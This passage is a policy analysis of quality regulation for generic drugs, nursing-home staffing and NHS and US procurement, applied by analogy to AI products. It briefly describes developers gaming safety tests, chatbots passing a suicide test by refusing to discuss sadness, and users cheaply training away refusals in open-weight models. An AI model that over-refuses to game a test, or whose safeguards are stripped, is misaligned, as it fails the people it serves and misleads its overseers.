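Since buyers can't check quality, they depend on the FDA's inspectors. GAO's figures only partly support the common criticism that inspectors visit foreign factories less often than American ones. The table divides each year's inspections by the number of plants in January 2024, so the rates are approximate.

| Fiscal year | Inspections per 100 US plants | Per 100 Indian plants | Per 100 Chinese plants |
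|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 35 | 52 | 34 |
| 2020 | 19 | 26 | 6 |
| 2021 | 15 | 2 | 5 |
| 2022 | 25 | 14 | 3 |
| 2023 | 22 | 36 | 18 |

The FDA inspected Indian plants at least as often as American ones except in 2021 and 2022, when the pandemic restricted travel. The inspection counts include visits made before a new drug was approved, so they overstate how often inspectors returned to check a plant that was already selling drugs.

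Advance notice made a clearer difference. The FDA usually inspected American plants with little or no warning but gave foreign plants weeks or months of notice, partly because inspectors needed visas. A plant with eight weeks' notice has time to clean up, and a dishonest one can hide or rewrite its records.

In March 2022 the FDA began a trial of unannounced inspections in India, later extended to China. Ball and colleagues compared the results at Indian plants that had an announced inspection before the trial and an unannounced one during it. The odds of the worst result, problems serious enough for the FDA to take action, rose by nearly 250%. A plant with a 10% chance of that result with notice would have about a 28% chance without it.

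Some of that increase may have other causes. GAO reports that most earlier foreign inspections had only one investigator, but that for safety reasons the FDA sent two to each unannounced inspection in the trial. Two people may find more problems than one. The unannounced visits also came later, after a long gap in which some plants may have got worse. Even so, the increase is large, and a warning very likely helps a bad plant do better in an inspection.

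The FDA has since moved quickly towards unannounced inspections. Miller and Zeta report in *Investing in FDA's Inspectional Enterprise* that 87% of inspections by the agency's India office were unannounced in the first part of fiscal 2026, up from 47% in 2025. In China the share rose from 19% to 61%.

Newer inspection results also make the country of manufacture a less useful guide to quality. When the FDA announced wider use of surprise inspections in 2025, it said it had found serious deficiencies more than twice as often abroad as at home, across food and medical products. But for drugs alone, the FDA's *Report on the State of Pharmaceutical Quality* shows that 21.6% of American inspections in fiscal 2025 received the worst result, compared with 17.9% of Indian ones and 8.0% of Chinese ones. These rates don't rank countries fairly either, because half of the American sites on the FDA's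 list make medical gases such as oxygen, and most Chinese inspections that year were still announced in advance.

Inspections seem to improve the plants that fail them. Plants typically fix their processes after a bad result, which makes later drug shortages less likely, according to research described by Gies College of Business (2025). But the FDA can't always act on what it finds. In 2023 it barred two factories owned by the Indian company Intas from the American market, partly because workers had manipulated test records. It exempted the company's bupropion, an antidepressant, from the ban under a practice it uses to avoid shortages, according to ProPublica.

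### Testing the pills themselves

Laboratory tests can check the drugs patients take, which an inspector's visit to a factory on a particular day cannot do. The FDA does little of this testing. ProPublica counted fewer than 650 tests in the agency's quality surveillance programme since 2018, for a market that fills billions of prescriptions. About 94% passed. The European Union requires laboratories within its borders to test every batch that arrives from India or China.

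Military doctors had worried for years that some generics weren't working properly, and in 2023 the US Defense Department decided to have the most important ones tested. It used Valisure, a private laboratory in Connecticut, which bought the drugs from ordinary wholesalers and measured contaminants, the dose and how fast each pill dissolved. An expert panel then rated each supplier's version green, yellow or red, and other laboratories confirmed the red results.

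Clark-Joseph (2026), in *Poisoned Pills*, gives results for 25 drugs and 359 suppliers, counting a supplier once for each drug it makes. The panel rated 72% green and 15% red. A *New England Journal of Medicine* article attached to the testimony breaks down the results for 13 of the drugs, including these:

| Drug | Use | Green | Yellow | Red | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnesium sulfate | Magnesium deficiency | 7 | 0 | 0 | None |
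| Vancomycin | Infections | 20 | 0 | 1 | Arsenic |
| Metformin | Diabetes | 20 | 7 | 3 | An industrial solvent |
| Atorvastatin | High cholesterol | 11 | 3 | 5 | Lead, arsenic, lithium |
| Tacrolimus | Preventing organ rejection | 4 | 4 | 4 | Dissolves too fast |
| All 13 drugs | | 166 | 27 | 35 | |

Versions of the same drug varied widely. If each supplier in this sample sold the same amount of tacrolimus, a transplant patient would be as likely to get a red version as a green one.

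Valisure found no link between price and quality among suppliers of potassium chloride, and Clark-Joseph cites similar results for other drugs. So a hospital that knew the ratings could often buy a better version without paying more. The health provider Kaiser Permanente already requires independent testing for some of the generics it buys.

Clark-Joseph co-founded Valisure, which sells this kind of testing, so the company gains if buyers lose faith in the FDA's assurances. The scores aren't meant to measure compliance or clinical effect, so a red rating doesn't mean that a drug is illegal or has harmed anyone. This may explain much of the gap between Valisure's results and the FDA's. The FDA objected to the Defense Department's plan and questioned both the tests and the laboratory. It cited its own 2020 study of more than 250 difficult-to-make drugs, which had found no problems. That study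 measured dose and dissolution but not contaminants such as arsenic.

Janet Woodcock, who ran drug safety at the FDA for many years, told ProPublica that the "huge, huge majority" of American drugs are fine and that good manufacturing protects quality better than random testing. Most versions in Valisure's results were green, which is consistent with her first claim, but that doesn't help patients who get a bad version.

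Robert Lodder, a chemist at the University of Kentucky, found a similar share of suspect drugs when he screened hundreds of thousands of samples of about 350 drugs that the university's hospital bought. About 10% of the drugs failed the first check. Some of those passed a second look, and Lodder reported 20 others to the FDA. The programme cost less than 0.01% of the hospital pharmacy's drug budget.

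### How far the comparison with AI goes

No study has tested whether AI developers behave like drug makers, so these findings can be applied to AI only by analogy.

Two companies hosting the same open-weight model are probably the closest match to two factories making the same generic. The weights are identical, like the approved design of a drug, but each host decides how far to compress them, which filters to add and whether to monitor users. Customers can compare hosts on price and speed much more easily than on whether the filters work, so a host with thin margins has the same reason to save money on safeguards as the maker of an old generic has to save on testing.

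Researchers could measure this spread by sending the same harmful requests many times to every host of one model. Since the weights are the same, any consistent difference would come from the hosts. The method would be similar to that of Noh and colleagues' drug study, but easier, because researchers wouldn't have to identify undisclosed factories or wait for patients to fall ill.

Private tests are roughly equivalent to surprise inspections. On one unpublished programming test, for example, GLM-5.2 fell short of Z.ai's own rating. Testers can also avoid being given a specially prepared version of a model by buying access as ordinary customers, just as Valisure buys pills from wholesalers.

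The size of the drug gap should not be assumed to apply to AI. If below-frontier developers handled a third of all AI use and their systems failed 54% more often, they would cause about 44% of the harm, assuming equally serious failures. But in the Singapore test of conversations about suicide, Character.AI's characters did badly about five times as often as GPT-5.5. Drug makers need approval before they can sell anything, and most AI developers don't. This might partly explain the larger gap, but the two measures are too different to show that it does.

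Testing an AI model is also harder than testing a drug for contamination, because the model's behavior depends on who is using it and how. The amount of arsenic in a pill is the same whoever swallows it, and regulators can set a limit. A chatbot may answer a homework question perfectly and then encourage a teenager's suicidal thoughts twenty messages into a conversation. Testers have to choose which users and situations to simulate, and a good result in one use is weak evidence of a good result in another.

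Models also change in ways that pills don't. A company that runs a closed model can replace it overnight, so a test from March may no longer apply in April. The company can also fix a fault for every user at once, which is far better than a drug recall. With open weights, a test of a particular file stays valid for that file, though not for altered copies, and nobody can recall the file. The FDA, by contrast, knows which factories may make each drug and can stop their shipments at the border.

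The analogy is weakest for deliberate misuse. Patients and hospitals don't want heart medicine contaminated with arsenic, so a quality label would push them towards better suppliers. A label could do the same for a parent choosing a chatbot or a hospital buying a triage assistant. But the attacker who robbed the Korean banks wanted a model that would help with break-ins, and a public rating would have shown which models had weak safeguards.

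## Nursing homes: what a minimum staffing rule does

Where buyers can't tell good providers from bad ones, a government can set a floor, a legal minimum that every provider must meet. Economists have studied what a floor does in American nursing homes, where states have set minimum staffing levels for decades. Like generic drug makers, nursing homes vary widely under the same federal rules. About 1.2 million people live in them, and most need help with basic tasks such as washing and eating. Few can easily move out if the care is poor.

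The usual measure of staffing is the hours nursing staff work in a day divided by the number of residents. It includes registered nurses, who have the most training; licensed practical nurses, who have less; and nurse aides, who do most of the washing, dressing and feeding.

Federal rules require "sufficient" nursing staff but give no number (Bowblis, 2022, *The Need for an Economically Feasible Nursing Home Staffing Regulation*). The rules also require a registered nurse on duty for eight hours a day. According to the Economic Policy Institute, more than half of homes broke the federal standard on at least one day in 2018, and 7% broke it on at least 30 days. Fifteen states set no minimum for daily nursing hours per resident, 29 require fewer than 3.5 hours, and six require 3.5 or more. Only Washington, D.C. requires 4.1 hours, the level that a study for the federal government suggested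 in 2001.

### The 2024 federal rule and its repeal

In May 2024, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the main public health insurance programmes, tried to set a national minimum staffing level. Its rule, *Medicare and Medicaid Programs; Minimum Staffing Standards for Long-Term Care Facilities* (2024), required 3.48 hours of nursing per resident per day, including at least 0.55 from registered nurses and 2.45 from aides. A registered nurse also had to be in the building at all times. Urban homes had up to three years to comply and rural homes up to five.

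CMS expected more than 79% of homes to need more staff. Urban homes in Louisiana would have needed nearly 96% more registered nurses to meet the 0.55-hour minimum, while homes in Delaware and Hawaii would not have needed any more.

CMS put the rule's average cost at $4.3 billion a year, about a tenth of the $43.4 billion that homes already spent on nursing staff. Critics cited an outside estimate of $6.8 billion. In one of CMS's examples, a home with 100 residents provides 2.5 hours of nursing per resident a day and needs to add 0.98 hours. Filling that gap with aides at $21 an hour would cost about $751,000 a year. The rule did not require Medicare, Medicaid or anyone else to pay homes more.

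Homes in areas with few nurses could apply for exemptions if they showed they were trying to hire. About 29% of all homes, and 67% of rural ones, were in areas where registered nurses were scarce enough to qualify. CMS refused exemptions to homes with the worst records.

The staffing minimums never took effect. Industry groups sued, and federal district courts in Texas and Iowa struck down the minimums in 2025. In July 2025 Congress barred CMS from enforcing them until 30 September 2034. CMS then repealed them, effective 2 February 2026. CMS's *Repeal of Minimum Staffing Standards for Long-Term Care Facilities* (2025) gives two main reasons: a single national standard did not account for local nurse shortages and differences in residents' needs, and rural and tribal homes might close. CMS estimated that the repeal would save $55 billion over ten years.

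Homes must still assess their residents' needs and hire enough staff to meet them, according to the Medicare Rights Center. In October, CMS (2026) also announced a $275 million programme with the states to recruit and keep nurses, which offers them up to $40,000 towards their student loans.

Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania had projected that the 2024 rule would save about 13,000 lives a year, according to Penn LDI, the university's health economics institute. At CMS's cost estimate, that comes to about $330,000 per life, far below the more than $10 million at which American agencies commonly value preventing a death. But homes that choose to hire more staff may also be better run in other ways, so forcing the rest to hire might help their residents less.

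### What earlier state minimums achieved

State rules offer a more direct test, because economists can compare homes that had to hire with homes that didn't. *Intended and Unintended Consequences of Minimum Staffing Standards for Nursing Homes* (Chen and Grabowski, 2015) tracked homes through rule changes in California and Ohio. Nursing hours rose by 5% on average. Inspectors issued fewer citations for severe problems, and some conditions that need intensive nursing improved. However, the homes relied more on aides relative to professional nurses and cut support staff.

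Matsudaira (2014), in *Government Regulation and the Quality of Healthcare*, found less encouraging results. He compared homes by how far they were below a new staffing minimum. Those furthest below had to hire the most, so their residents should have gained the most if extra staff improved care. Aide hours rose by 10% on average, and by up to 30% in some homes, but Matsudaira found no effect on residents' outcomes or overall quality.

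In 2018 California raised its minimum again, from 3.2 to 3.5 nursing hours per resident per day, and required aides to provide at least 2.4 of those hours. In *Do Minimum Staffing Levels Improve Nursing Home Quality*, Bowblis and Brunt (2024) compared California's homes with those in neighbouring states that had not changed their rules. Total nursing time rose by 4.8%, or about 11 minutes per resident per day. Of 13 quality measures, only incontinence among long-stay residents improved at the usual 5% significance level. Pressure ulcers and returns to hospital improved at the weaker 10% level. With 13 measures, chance alone would produce about one result at that level, so this is thin evidence of a benefit.

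Weak enforcement may explain some of these small effects. In 2019 only about 70% of California's homes met the new minimum for aides, and 90% met the minimum for total staffing. *The Impact of State Nursing Home Staffing Standards* (2016) found that homes added fewer staff than state standards required, possibly because inspectors focused on the quality of care and left homes some freedom over staffing. The studies may also miss some benefits. County Health Rankings' *State-level minimum nurse staffing requirements for nursing homes* notes that many don't account for staff turnover, training or the use of temporary workers.

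The largest recent study covers nearly 6,900 homes in 22 states from 2010 to 2023. Rachel Werner and three colleagues found that state minimums raised staffing, mostly of practical nurses and aides, without causing closures. Labour costs rose by about $273,000 a year per home, but revenue rose by about $546,000. Werner told Penn LDI that the extra revenue was hard to explain. States may have raised Medicaid rates, or homes may have admitted more short-stay Medicare patients, who bring in more money.

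If states did raise their rates, the study provides little evidence about the effects of the 2024 rule, which came with no such increase. LeadingAge, an association of care providers, also points out that the researchers did not check whether homes had cut cleaning, catering, activities or beds for Medicaid patients.

### Cutting what the rule doesn't count

A home can meet a minimum for total nursing hours by replacing expensive staff with cheaper ones. In CMS's examples, a registered nurse costs $44 an hour and an aide $21. A home that cuts six minutes of registered nurse time per resident and adds twelve minutes of aide time spends slightly less but can report six more minutes of nursing. This is probably why Chen and Grabowski found a shift towards aides. The 2024 rule would have limited that shift by setting separate minimums for registered nurses and aides.

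Even then, a home could save money on workers the rule doesn't cover. In *Nursing Home Staffing Requirements and Input Substitution*, Bowblis and Hyer (2013) studied homes across the country from 1999 to 2004 and found that homes employed fewer housekeeping, food service and activities staff where states raised their nursing requirements. Twelve more minutes of aide time a day for each of 100 residents costs about $153,000 a year. If its revenue stays the same, a home could cover that by dismissing about four cleaners or cooks, assuming each costs $18 an hour.

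CMS acknowledged in 2024 that homes might do this, and that its rule would then cost them much less than it had estimated. But residents would then have dirtier rooms, worse food or fewer activities.

A minimum can also become the normal level. Bowblis reports that after a state introduces or raises its minimum, most homes move towards a level just above it. California's code describes "sufficient nursing staff" as enough to provide 3.5 hours. A home with unusually ill residents may need far more, but the legal number makes it easier to argue that 3.5 is enough.

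### When a floor should help, in theory

The economist George Akerlof showed in 1970 how hidden quality can ruin a market. As an invented example, suppose there are equal numbers of good, middling and bad nursing homes, and families can't tell them apart.

| Type of home | Cost per resident per day | What the care is worth to a family |
|---|---|---|
| Good | $300 | $360 |
| Middling | $220 | $250 |
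| Bad | $150 | $120 |

Families will pay no more than the average value of care, about $243. Good homes can't cover their costs at that price, so they close. Families will then pay at most $185, the average value of care at the remaining homes, so the middling homes close too. Only bad homes remain, and their care costs more than it is worth to anyone.

A minimum standard that shuts out only the bad homes prevents this. The other two types are worth $305 on average, which is enough to keep both open. Hayne Leland found in 1979 that such standards help most when customers care a great deal about quality, get little from a poor version and would keep buying after a modest price rise, and when better quality is cheap to provide.

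Leland also warned that an industry that sets its own standard may well set it too high. In the example, a standard that also shut out the middling homes would let good homes charge $360 a day instead of $305, raising their daily profit from $5 to $60. Families who would have used a middling home would lose care that was worth more to them than it cost.

American nursing homes opposed the minimum staffing rule rather than trying to raise the minimum. This makes sense because Medicaid provides about two thirds of their revenue and states set its rates, so homes can't simply charge more when their costs rise. *Republicans' Plot Against Nursing Home Residents and Families*, an October 2026 report by the Senate Finance Committee Minority Staff, says nursing home executives gave millions of dollars to President Trump's political fundraising group around the time of the repeal. The report is partisan,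 written by Democrats who want to restore the rule.

Uri Ronnen showed in 1991 that a minimum quality standard can raise quality even at firms that already meet it. In his model, two firms keep their products far apart in quality to avoid competing hard on price. The standard forces the worse firm to improve. The better firm then improves a little to keep some distance, but the products still end up closer in quality, and competition pushes prices down.

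In a simple version of this model, the firms choose qualities of 4.8 and 25.3 on an arbitrary scale. A minimum quality of 8 leads the better firm to raise its quality to 26.0 and cut its price by about 10%. The share of people who buy from either firm rises from 79% to 81%. The better firm's profit falls by about a fifth, so it has a reason to oppose a minimum it easily meets.

But Ronnen assumed that customers can see quality. Families choosing a nursing home mostly can't, which may be why homes have tended to settle just above the minimum instead of competing to go higher.

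### Star ratings

To make quality visible to the public, CMS has rated each nursing home from one to five stars since 2008, based on inspections, staffing and measures of residents' health. Unlike a minimum staffing rule, ratings give a home some reason to keep improving once it meets the minimum, and they leave families free to choose a cheaper home.

For years, though, homes reported their own staffing. CMS switched to payroll records in 2018, and Kaiser Health News found that about seven in ten homes had lower staffing under the new method, with an average drop of 12%. Some of these homes may have reported accurately but brought in extra staff for the two weeks before an inspection, the only period the old figures covered.

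Homes also report much of the health data themselves. In a 2020 study, Sanghavi, Pan and Caudry checked these reports against Medicare hospital claims and found that homes had reported only 57.5% of the falls that caused major injuries. A home that hides its falls can therefore look safer than one that reports them.

Accurate data can also mislead when averaged. *Association of Staffing Instability With Quality of Nursing Home Care* notes that the ratings use average staffing, but daily figures show different patterns. For example, a home with 4 hours of nursing per resident on weekdays and 2.2 at weekends averages 3.49, just above the 2024 minimum.

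Ratings can also help enforce a staffing minimum. In 2018 CMS said it would lower the ratings of homes that did not have a registered nurse on duty for the required eight hours, according to *Assessing the impact of enforcement and compliance with minimum staffing standards*. The threat of a lower rating gives homes a reason to comply even if inspectors rarely visit.

### Extra inspections for the worst homes

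CMS's Special Focus Facility programme targets homes with long records of serious problems. Inspectors visit them about every six months, roughly twice as often as other homes. A home can leave the programme if it improves, but otherwise it can lose its Medicare and Medicaid payments, which few homes could survive.

The programme has had room for only about 88 homes at a time, or 0.6% of the total, while several hundred others with similar records wait as candidates. Improvements often didn't last. In 2017 Kaiser Health News looked at homes that had left the programme before 2014 and were still open, and found that slightly more than half had harmed residents or put them in serious danger within the previous three years. That figure has no comparison group, so the inspections may still have helped while they continued. In 2022 CMS made it harder to leave the programme and began monitoring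 homes for three years afterwards.

Extra inspections cost good homes nothing and don't depend on families reading a website. But they start only after a home has built up a bad record, and by then many residents may have suffered.

### What an AI regulator would need to know

Before copying the staffing rule, an AI regulator would need evidence that improving whatever it measures reduces harm. A law requiring every companion chatbot to recognise a user in crisis and show a helpline number would be easy to check, as nursing hours are, and might do some good. But Grok's poor result in the Singapore test showed that recognising a crisis is not enough. A limit on harmful replies over a whole simulated conversation would target the harm more directly, though it would be more expensive to test.

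The regulator would also need to know how many products would fail. If it allowed at most 20% of conversations in the Singapore test to contain five or more harmful marks, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 would pass. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.3, Replika and all three Character.AI characters would fail. A rule that most of the market fails is hard to enforce and invites the kind of opposition that defeated the 2024 staffing rule.

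A minimum standard suits AI better than nursing homes in one respect. A home must pay for every extra hour of care, but an app maker can add a filter once and use it in millions of conversations, or rent a safer model from another company. This makes quality fairly cheap to provide, which is one of Leland's conditions. The advantage is smaller for harms that need human reviewers, and much smaller where customers want the harmful behaviour, as on nudification sites.

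Developers would probably cut back on whatever the test left out. A company could pass a suicide test by making its chatbot refuse to discuss sadness at all, which might drive away the users who most need to talk. It could also pay for the work needed to pass by cutting the staff who handle reports of sexual content. The regulator could limit the first problem by also counting unnecessary refusals, as China already does in its pass marks for public chatbots. The second is harder to prevent because no test covers everything a company does.

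Self-reported figures would need outside checks from the start. For example, California will collect crisis-referral figures from companion chatbot operators, but the operators will count the referrals themselves. Server logs that an auditor can sample would be the nearest equivalent to payroll records, and testers posing as ordinary users could supplement them.

A Special Focus programme for AI would need a list of providers and a way to punish them. CMS has a list of every nursing home it pays and can stop the payments. No regulator has a complete list of companion apps or of companies hosting open-weight models, and most of these companies receive no public money that a regulator could withhold. App stores could supply part of the list and remove the worst apps. Incident reports would be an unreliable way to identify the worst providers, because they over-represent large companies.

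Finally, the regulator would need clear legal authority to set a number. The Texas court rejected the staffing minimums because it found that Congress had not given the health department the power to impose them. Better evidence about the right number of hours would not have changed that finding.

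## Purchasing standards: the NHS and the US government

Even without a new law, a hospital can require the AI products it buys to meet safety conditions. These purchasing standards bind only companies that want to sell to that buyer, but England's National Health Service (NHS) and the US government buy so much that their standards could affect many developers below the frontier.

### How much AI scribes differ

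The NHS has gone furthest with AI scribes, which transcribe a consultation and then use a language model to summarise it as the doctor's notes. Some also draft referral letters or suggest codes for the patient's record. NHS England's *NHS backs AI notetaking to free up more face-to-face care* (2026) estimates that scribes could save two or three minutes per consultation.

In *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, Draper, Cox and colleagues (2025) cite a directory that listed more than 88 AI medical scribes in August 2025, up from 40 sixteen months earlier. They played recordings of the same eight acted consultations to seven commercial scribes and compared the notes with a transcript. The median number of omissions per consultation ranged from one to six across the products, and all of them made errors.

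Omissions made up 84% of all errors. Another 8% were hallucinations, which are statements with no basis in the recording, such as describing a non-smoker as a pipe smoker. Four doctors rated how serious each error could be, and considered 19% of the hallucinations serious, compared with 5% of the omissions. But omissions were so common that they accounted for 60% of the serious errors. Omissions are probably also harder for a busy doctor to catch, because nothing on the page looks wrong.

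The scribes did worst when the consultation was unclear. The median was five errors for a rash with an uncertain diagnosis and none for a straightforward headache. A supplier that chooses its own demonstration can therefore make a mediocre product look very good.

Draper and colleagues ran their tests between August 2024 and January 2025, and the products have probably improved since. But UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) describes a later test by the US Veterans Health Administration with similar results. Thirty raters compared notes by 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians without knowing who or what had written them, and the clinicians' notes scored higher for all five recorded visits. The clinicians had no patient to look after while they listened, so their notes may have been better than usual.

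### What NHS England asks suppliers to prove

NHS England first published its *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* in April 2025. The table shows the main evidence requested in the guidance and the later supplier register.

| Evidence | Who produces it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| DCB0129 safety case | Supplier | Hazards in the product's design |
| DCB0160 safety case | Hospital or GP practice | Hazards of using the product in that particular place |
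| Data protection impact assessment | Hospital or GP practice | Risks to patients' privacy |
| Digital Technology Assessment Criteria | Supplier | Clinical safety, data protection, security and compatibility with other systems |
| Class 1 medical-device registration | Supplier | Compliance with device law, including monitoring after sale |
| Evidence of benefit in the NHS | Supplier | Case studies or reports |

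In June 2025 Alec Price-Forbes, NHS England's national chief clinical information officer, told NHS organisations in a letter that scribes that didn't meet these conditions were "still being widely used in clinical practice", according to Healthcare Management's *Doctors ‘using unapproved AI software’ to record appointments, investigation reveals*. Patient Safety Learning's *NHSE orders trusts to halt ‘safety risk’ AI projects* (2025) reports that the letter also warned that the local trust, the practice or the individual clinician would be liable for using them. That liability gives doctors a strong reason to choose carefully, but it doesn't help them tell which products are accurate.

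NHS England launched a national register of ambient voice technology suppliers on 16 January 2026. It had 19 suppliers at launch and 30 by 8 October, according to NHS England's *Ambient Voice Technology Self-Certified Supplier Registry*. Suppliers certify themselves. Under NHS England's *Supplier Ambient Voice Technology (AVT) Self Certified Registry* (2025), they submit documents, a price list, a signed declaration and a video of up to three minutes for each function. Staff check that the submission is complete and give feedback on the videos. NHS England does not endorse the suppliers, and it leaves all assurance to the hospital or practice that buys the product.

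The register saves GP practices work by keeping each supplier's safety documents in one place. But NHS England doesn't test the scribes on a common set of recordings, as Draper and colleagues did, so a product that left out six details per consultation could join the register if its supplier submitted the right documents.

### When a scribe stopped being a medical device

The device requirement weakened in July 2026, when the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) announced that a scribe isn't a medical device if its maker intends it only to transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to check. MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026) gives the example of two scribes that work identically. Only one is a device, because its maker claims that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning", while the other maker sells its scribe as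 an administrative aid. A supplier may therefore be able to avoid regulation by changing its advertising.

The Royal College of Physicians' *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision* objects that a summary already involves medical judgement, because the software decides which parts of the conversation matter. The college also expects doctors and hospitals to bear more of the responsibility for errors.

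Class 1 registration was never a strong check on accuracy, since only devices in higher classes need a certificate from an outside body. Losing information about failures probably matters more. Makers of registered devices must monitor their products after sale and report serious incidents to the MHRA, according to Bird & Bird's *Ambient scribing in the NHS*. Device law no longer imposes those duties on makers of simple scribes, although the NHS's own clinical safety standards still apply.

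The register's rules are now unclear on whether suppliers need Class 1 registration. When NHS England revised its notice to suppliers in July, it removed this registration from the list of things they must demonstrate but left the requirement in the opening paragraph.

NHS England and the MHRA also wrote to hospital boards that month. Their letter, *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (NHS England, 2026), recommends contracts that let the buyer audit a supplier and deal with problems whenever the underlying AI model changes. A contract can require a new test after each update, and a buyer can write a contract faster than a legislature can pass a law.

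### Whether NHS organisations follow the rules

The only national figures on compliance cover digital tools of every kind. Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues sent freedom-of-information requests to 239 NHS organisations in early 2025 for *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards* (2025). The organisations had both of the required safety cases for only 17% of the tools with usable records, and neither for 70%.

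Missing paperwork doesn't prove that a tool is unsafe, and many of these tools don't use AI. Most of the data predate the warning about scribes, so compliance may have improved. The two standards are already legal requirements, but no central body monitors compliance with them. The register leaves the final checks to the same organisations that had often failed to document them.

### Ontario tested scribes and approved them anyway

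The Canadian province of Ontario did test scribes before approving them. Its purchasing agency, Supply Ontario, gave every supplier the same two simulated consultations and had medical professionals assess the notes. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) found that all 20 approved products had made errors. Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed. Nine made things up, including "no masses found" when nobody had discussed masses. Seventeen left out important details about the patient's mental health in at least one test.

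These errors hardly affected the result because accuracy was worth only 20 of the 530 points, while a supplier's presence in Ontario was worth 159. No single criterion had a minimum score, so a supplier with no points for accuracy, security or bias controls could still have scored 407, above the pass mark of 371.

The test was also easy to cheat on, because suppliers processed the recordings on their own and signed a statement that they had not edited the notes. Eleven of the 20 suppliers did not provide an outside security audit or certificate.

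Supply Ontario rejected the auditor's advice to give accuracy and security more weight, but agreed to set minimum scores in future. The minimum scores are the more important reform, because points for having a local office should not offset prescribing errors. They will help only if Supply Ontario sets them high enough to exclude products like those that recorded the wrong drug.

### Federal rules for buying AI

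In April 2025 the White House budget office, OMB, issued two memos on AI, one of which covers how federal agencies use it. For "high-impact" uses, agencies must provide human oversight, offer remedies or appeals to people affected by a decision, and stop using systems that don't comply, according to the National Law Review. Agencies can waive these requirements but must publish their reasons. They must also publish a yearly list of their AI uses.

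The other memo, OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), covers purchasing. It applies to requests for bids issued after 1 October 2025 and replaced a Biden-era memo, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*. The administration wanted faster buying as well as trustworthy products. In its announcement, the White House (2025) quoted an official who blamed "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes" for slow adoption.

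Cloud services face a much stricter check than self-certification. Under the FedRAMP programme, an independent assessor typically tests a service's security, and other agencies can reuse the resulting authorisation. The assessment mainly concerns whether an attacker could break into the service or steal its data, so an authorised cloud company could still host an open-weight model that readily helps with cyberattacks.

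The US government has also excluded some models because of the country they come from. In March 2025 parts of the Commerce Department told staff not to use DeepSeek on government devices, and the defence policy act for fiscal 2026 ordered the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's AI from its systems. The No Adversarial AI Act, a bill introduced in June 2025, would extend restrictions on Chinese AI across the federal government, with exceptions for purposes such as research.

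These bans are hard to apply to derivative models. An agency can easily block DeepSeek's app, but it may not know that a contractor's coding tool is built on a Chinese open-weight model, as Cursor's Composer 2 is. In their November report, the House Committee on Homeland Security and the Select Committee on China devote one group of recommendations, "Know What Is Running", to this problem.

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that many agencies buy from. In March 2026, it proposed requiring contractors to identify every AI system they used in their work for the government, according to Fox Rothschild's *What GSA's New Draft AI Procurement Clause Could Mean* (2026). The draft also barred AI components made or controlled by non-US entities.

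Small firms would have found this difficult. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* gives the example of a hypothetical 200-person company that sells a document tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The company would have to vouch for its AI provider's compliance, even though it had bought access on standard terms that it couldn't negotiate. The Coalition for Government Procurement (2026), a suppliers' group, suggested exempting AI that is built into ordinary commercial tools or only supports the contractor's work. A small firm would then not have to investigate the AI in its word processor, but the exemption would also cover many products that could contain a renamed open-weight model.

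GSA published a less strict draft in June and asked for comments. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) notes that the draft focuses on large language models and protects contractors' trade secrets. Agencies would still struggle to enforce any ban on Chinese models unless contractors had to disclose the base model.

### Paying in advance for safer open models

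Governments can also use their money to encourage companies to develop products that don't exist yet. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) proposes an advance market commitment. The government would promise a fixed payment to American developers whose open-weight models met published criteria for performance and safety. It would pay only on delivery and take no shares in the companies. Donors used a similar $1.5 billion promise to encourage the supply of pneumonia vaccines to poor countries.

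Hedlin thinks the commitment would need to be worth tens of billions of dollars, because investors are reluctant to fund models that developers give away. He also wants agencies that benefit from running their own models to favour secure American open-weight ones. He suggests that frontier companies sell smaller developers the right to train on their models' answers.

Purchasing standards could affect companies that never sell to the government, without inspectors having to find them. Airbnb and DoorDash, for example, would have good reason to switch to a safer model that was as cheap and capable as the Chinese ones they use.

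But the safety criteria would be hard to write because users can cheaply train away a model's refusals after delivery. Hedlin expects American researchers to develop safeguards that users can't easily remove, but the government should pay only after testers have tried to remove them. Criminals could also keep using GLM-5.3, so the commitment would do more to improve ordinary products than to prevent deliberate misuse.

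### How a buyer's standard spreads

A purchasing standard can affect other customers if it is cheaper for a supplier to sell everyone the same product. Suppose a company sells 10,000 scribe licences a year, 3,000 of them to the NHS, and the NHS requires an accuracy check that costs £10 per licence. Adding the check to the other 7,000 licences would cost £70,000. If maintaining a separate version without it cost £100,000, the company would include it for everyone. If the check cost £50 per licence, extending it to everyone would cost £350,000, so the company would probably sell two versions.

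Companies can fairly easily make separate versions of their software, often by switching a filter on for one customer and off for another. OpenAI and Anthropic already offer special versions of their models to the US government. Purchasing standards will therefore probably spread further when they require changes to the shared model or to how a company tests it than when a supplier can comply by changing a setting.

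Office equipment is the best-known precedent. In 1992 the US Environmental Protection Agency introduced the voluntary Energy Star label for computers that switched to a low-power mode when idle. In April 1993 President Clinton ordered federal agencies to buy computers, monitors and printers that met the standard. The order described the government as the world's largest buyer of computer equipment. By the end of the decade, most new computers and nearly all new monitors and printers qualified for the label.

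Manufacturers had reasons besides the order to adopt Energy Star. Laptops already used similar technology to save their batteries, adding it to desktops cost little, and the label also appealed to private buyers. But later surveys found that many office computers never went to sleep, often because someone had disabled the feature. Users can similarly disable the safeguards on open-weight AI models.

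Construction provides better evidence of cause and effect. In 2014 Timothy Simcoe and Michael Toffel compared Californian cities that required green standards for their own new buildings with similar cities that didn't. In the cities with the requirement, private developers became more likely to use the same standard, and more local building professionals trained in it. A large healthcare buyer might similarly create demand for independent testers of AI scribes, whom private clinics could then hire.

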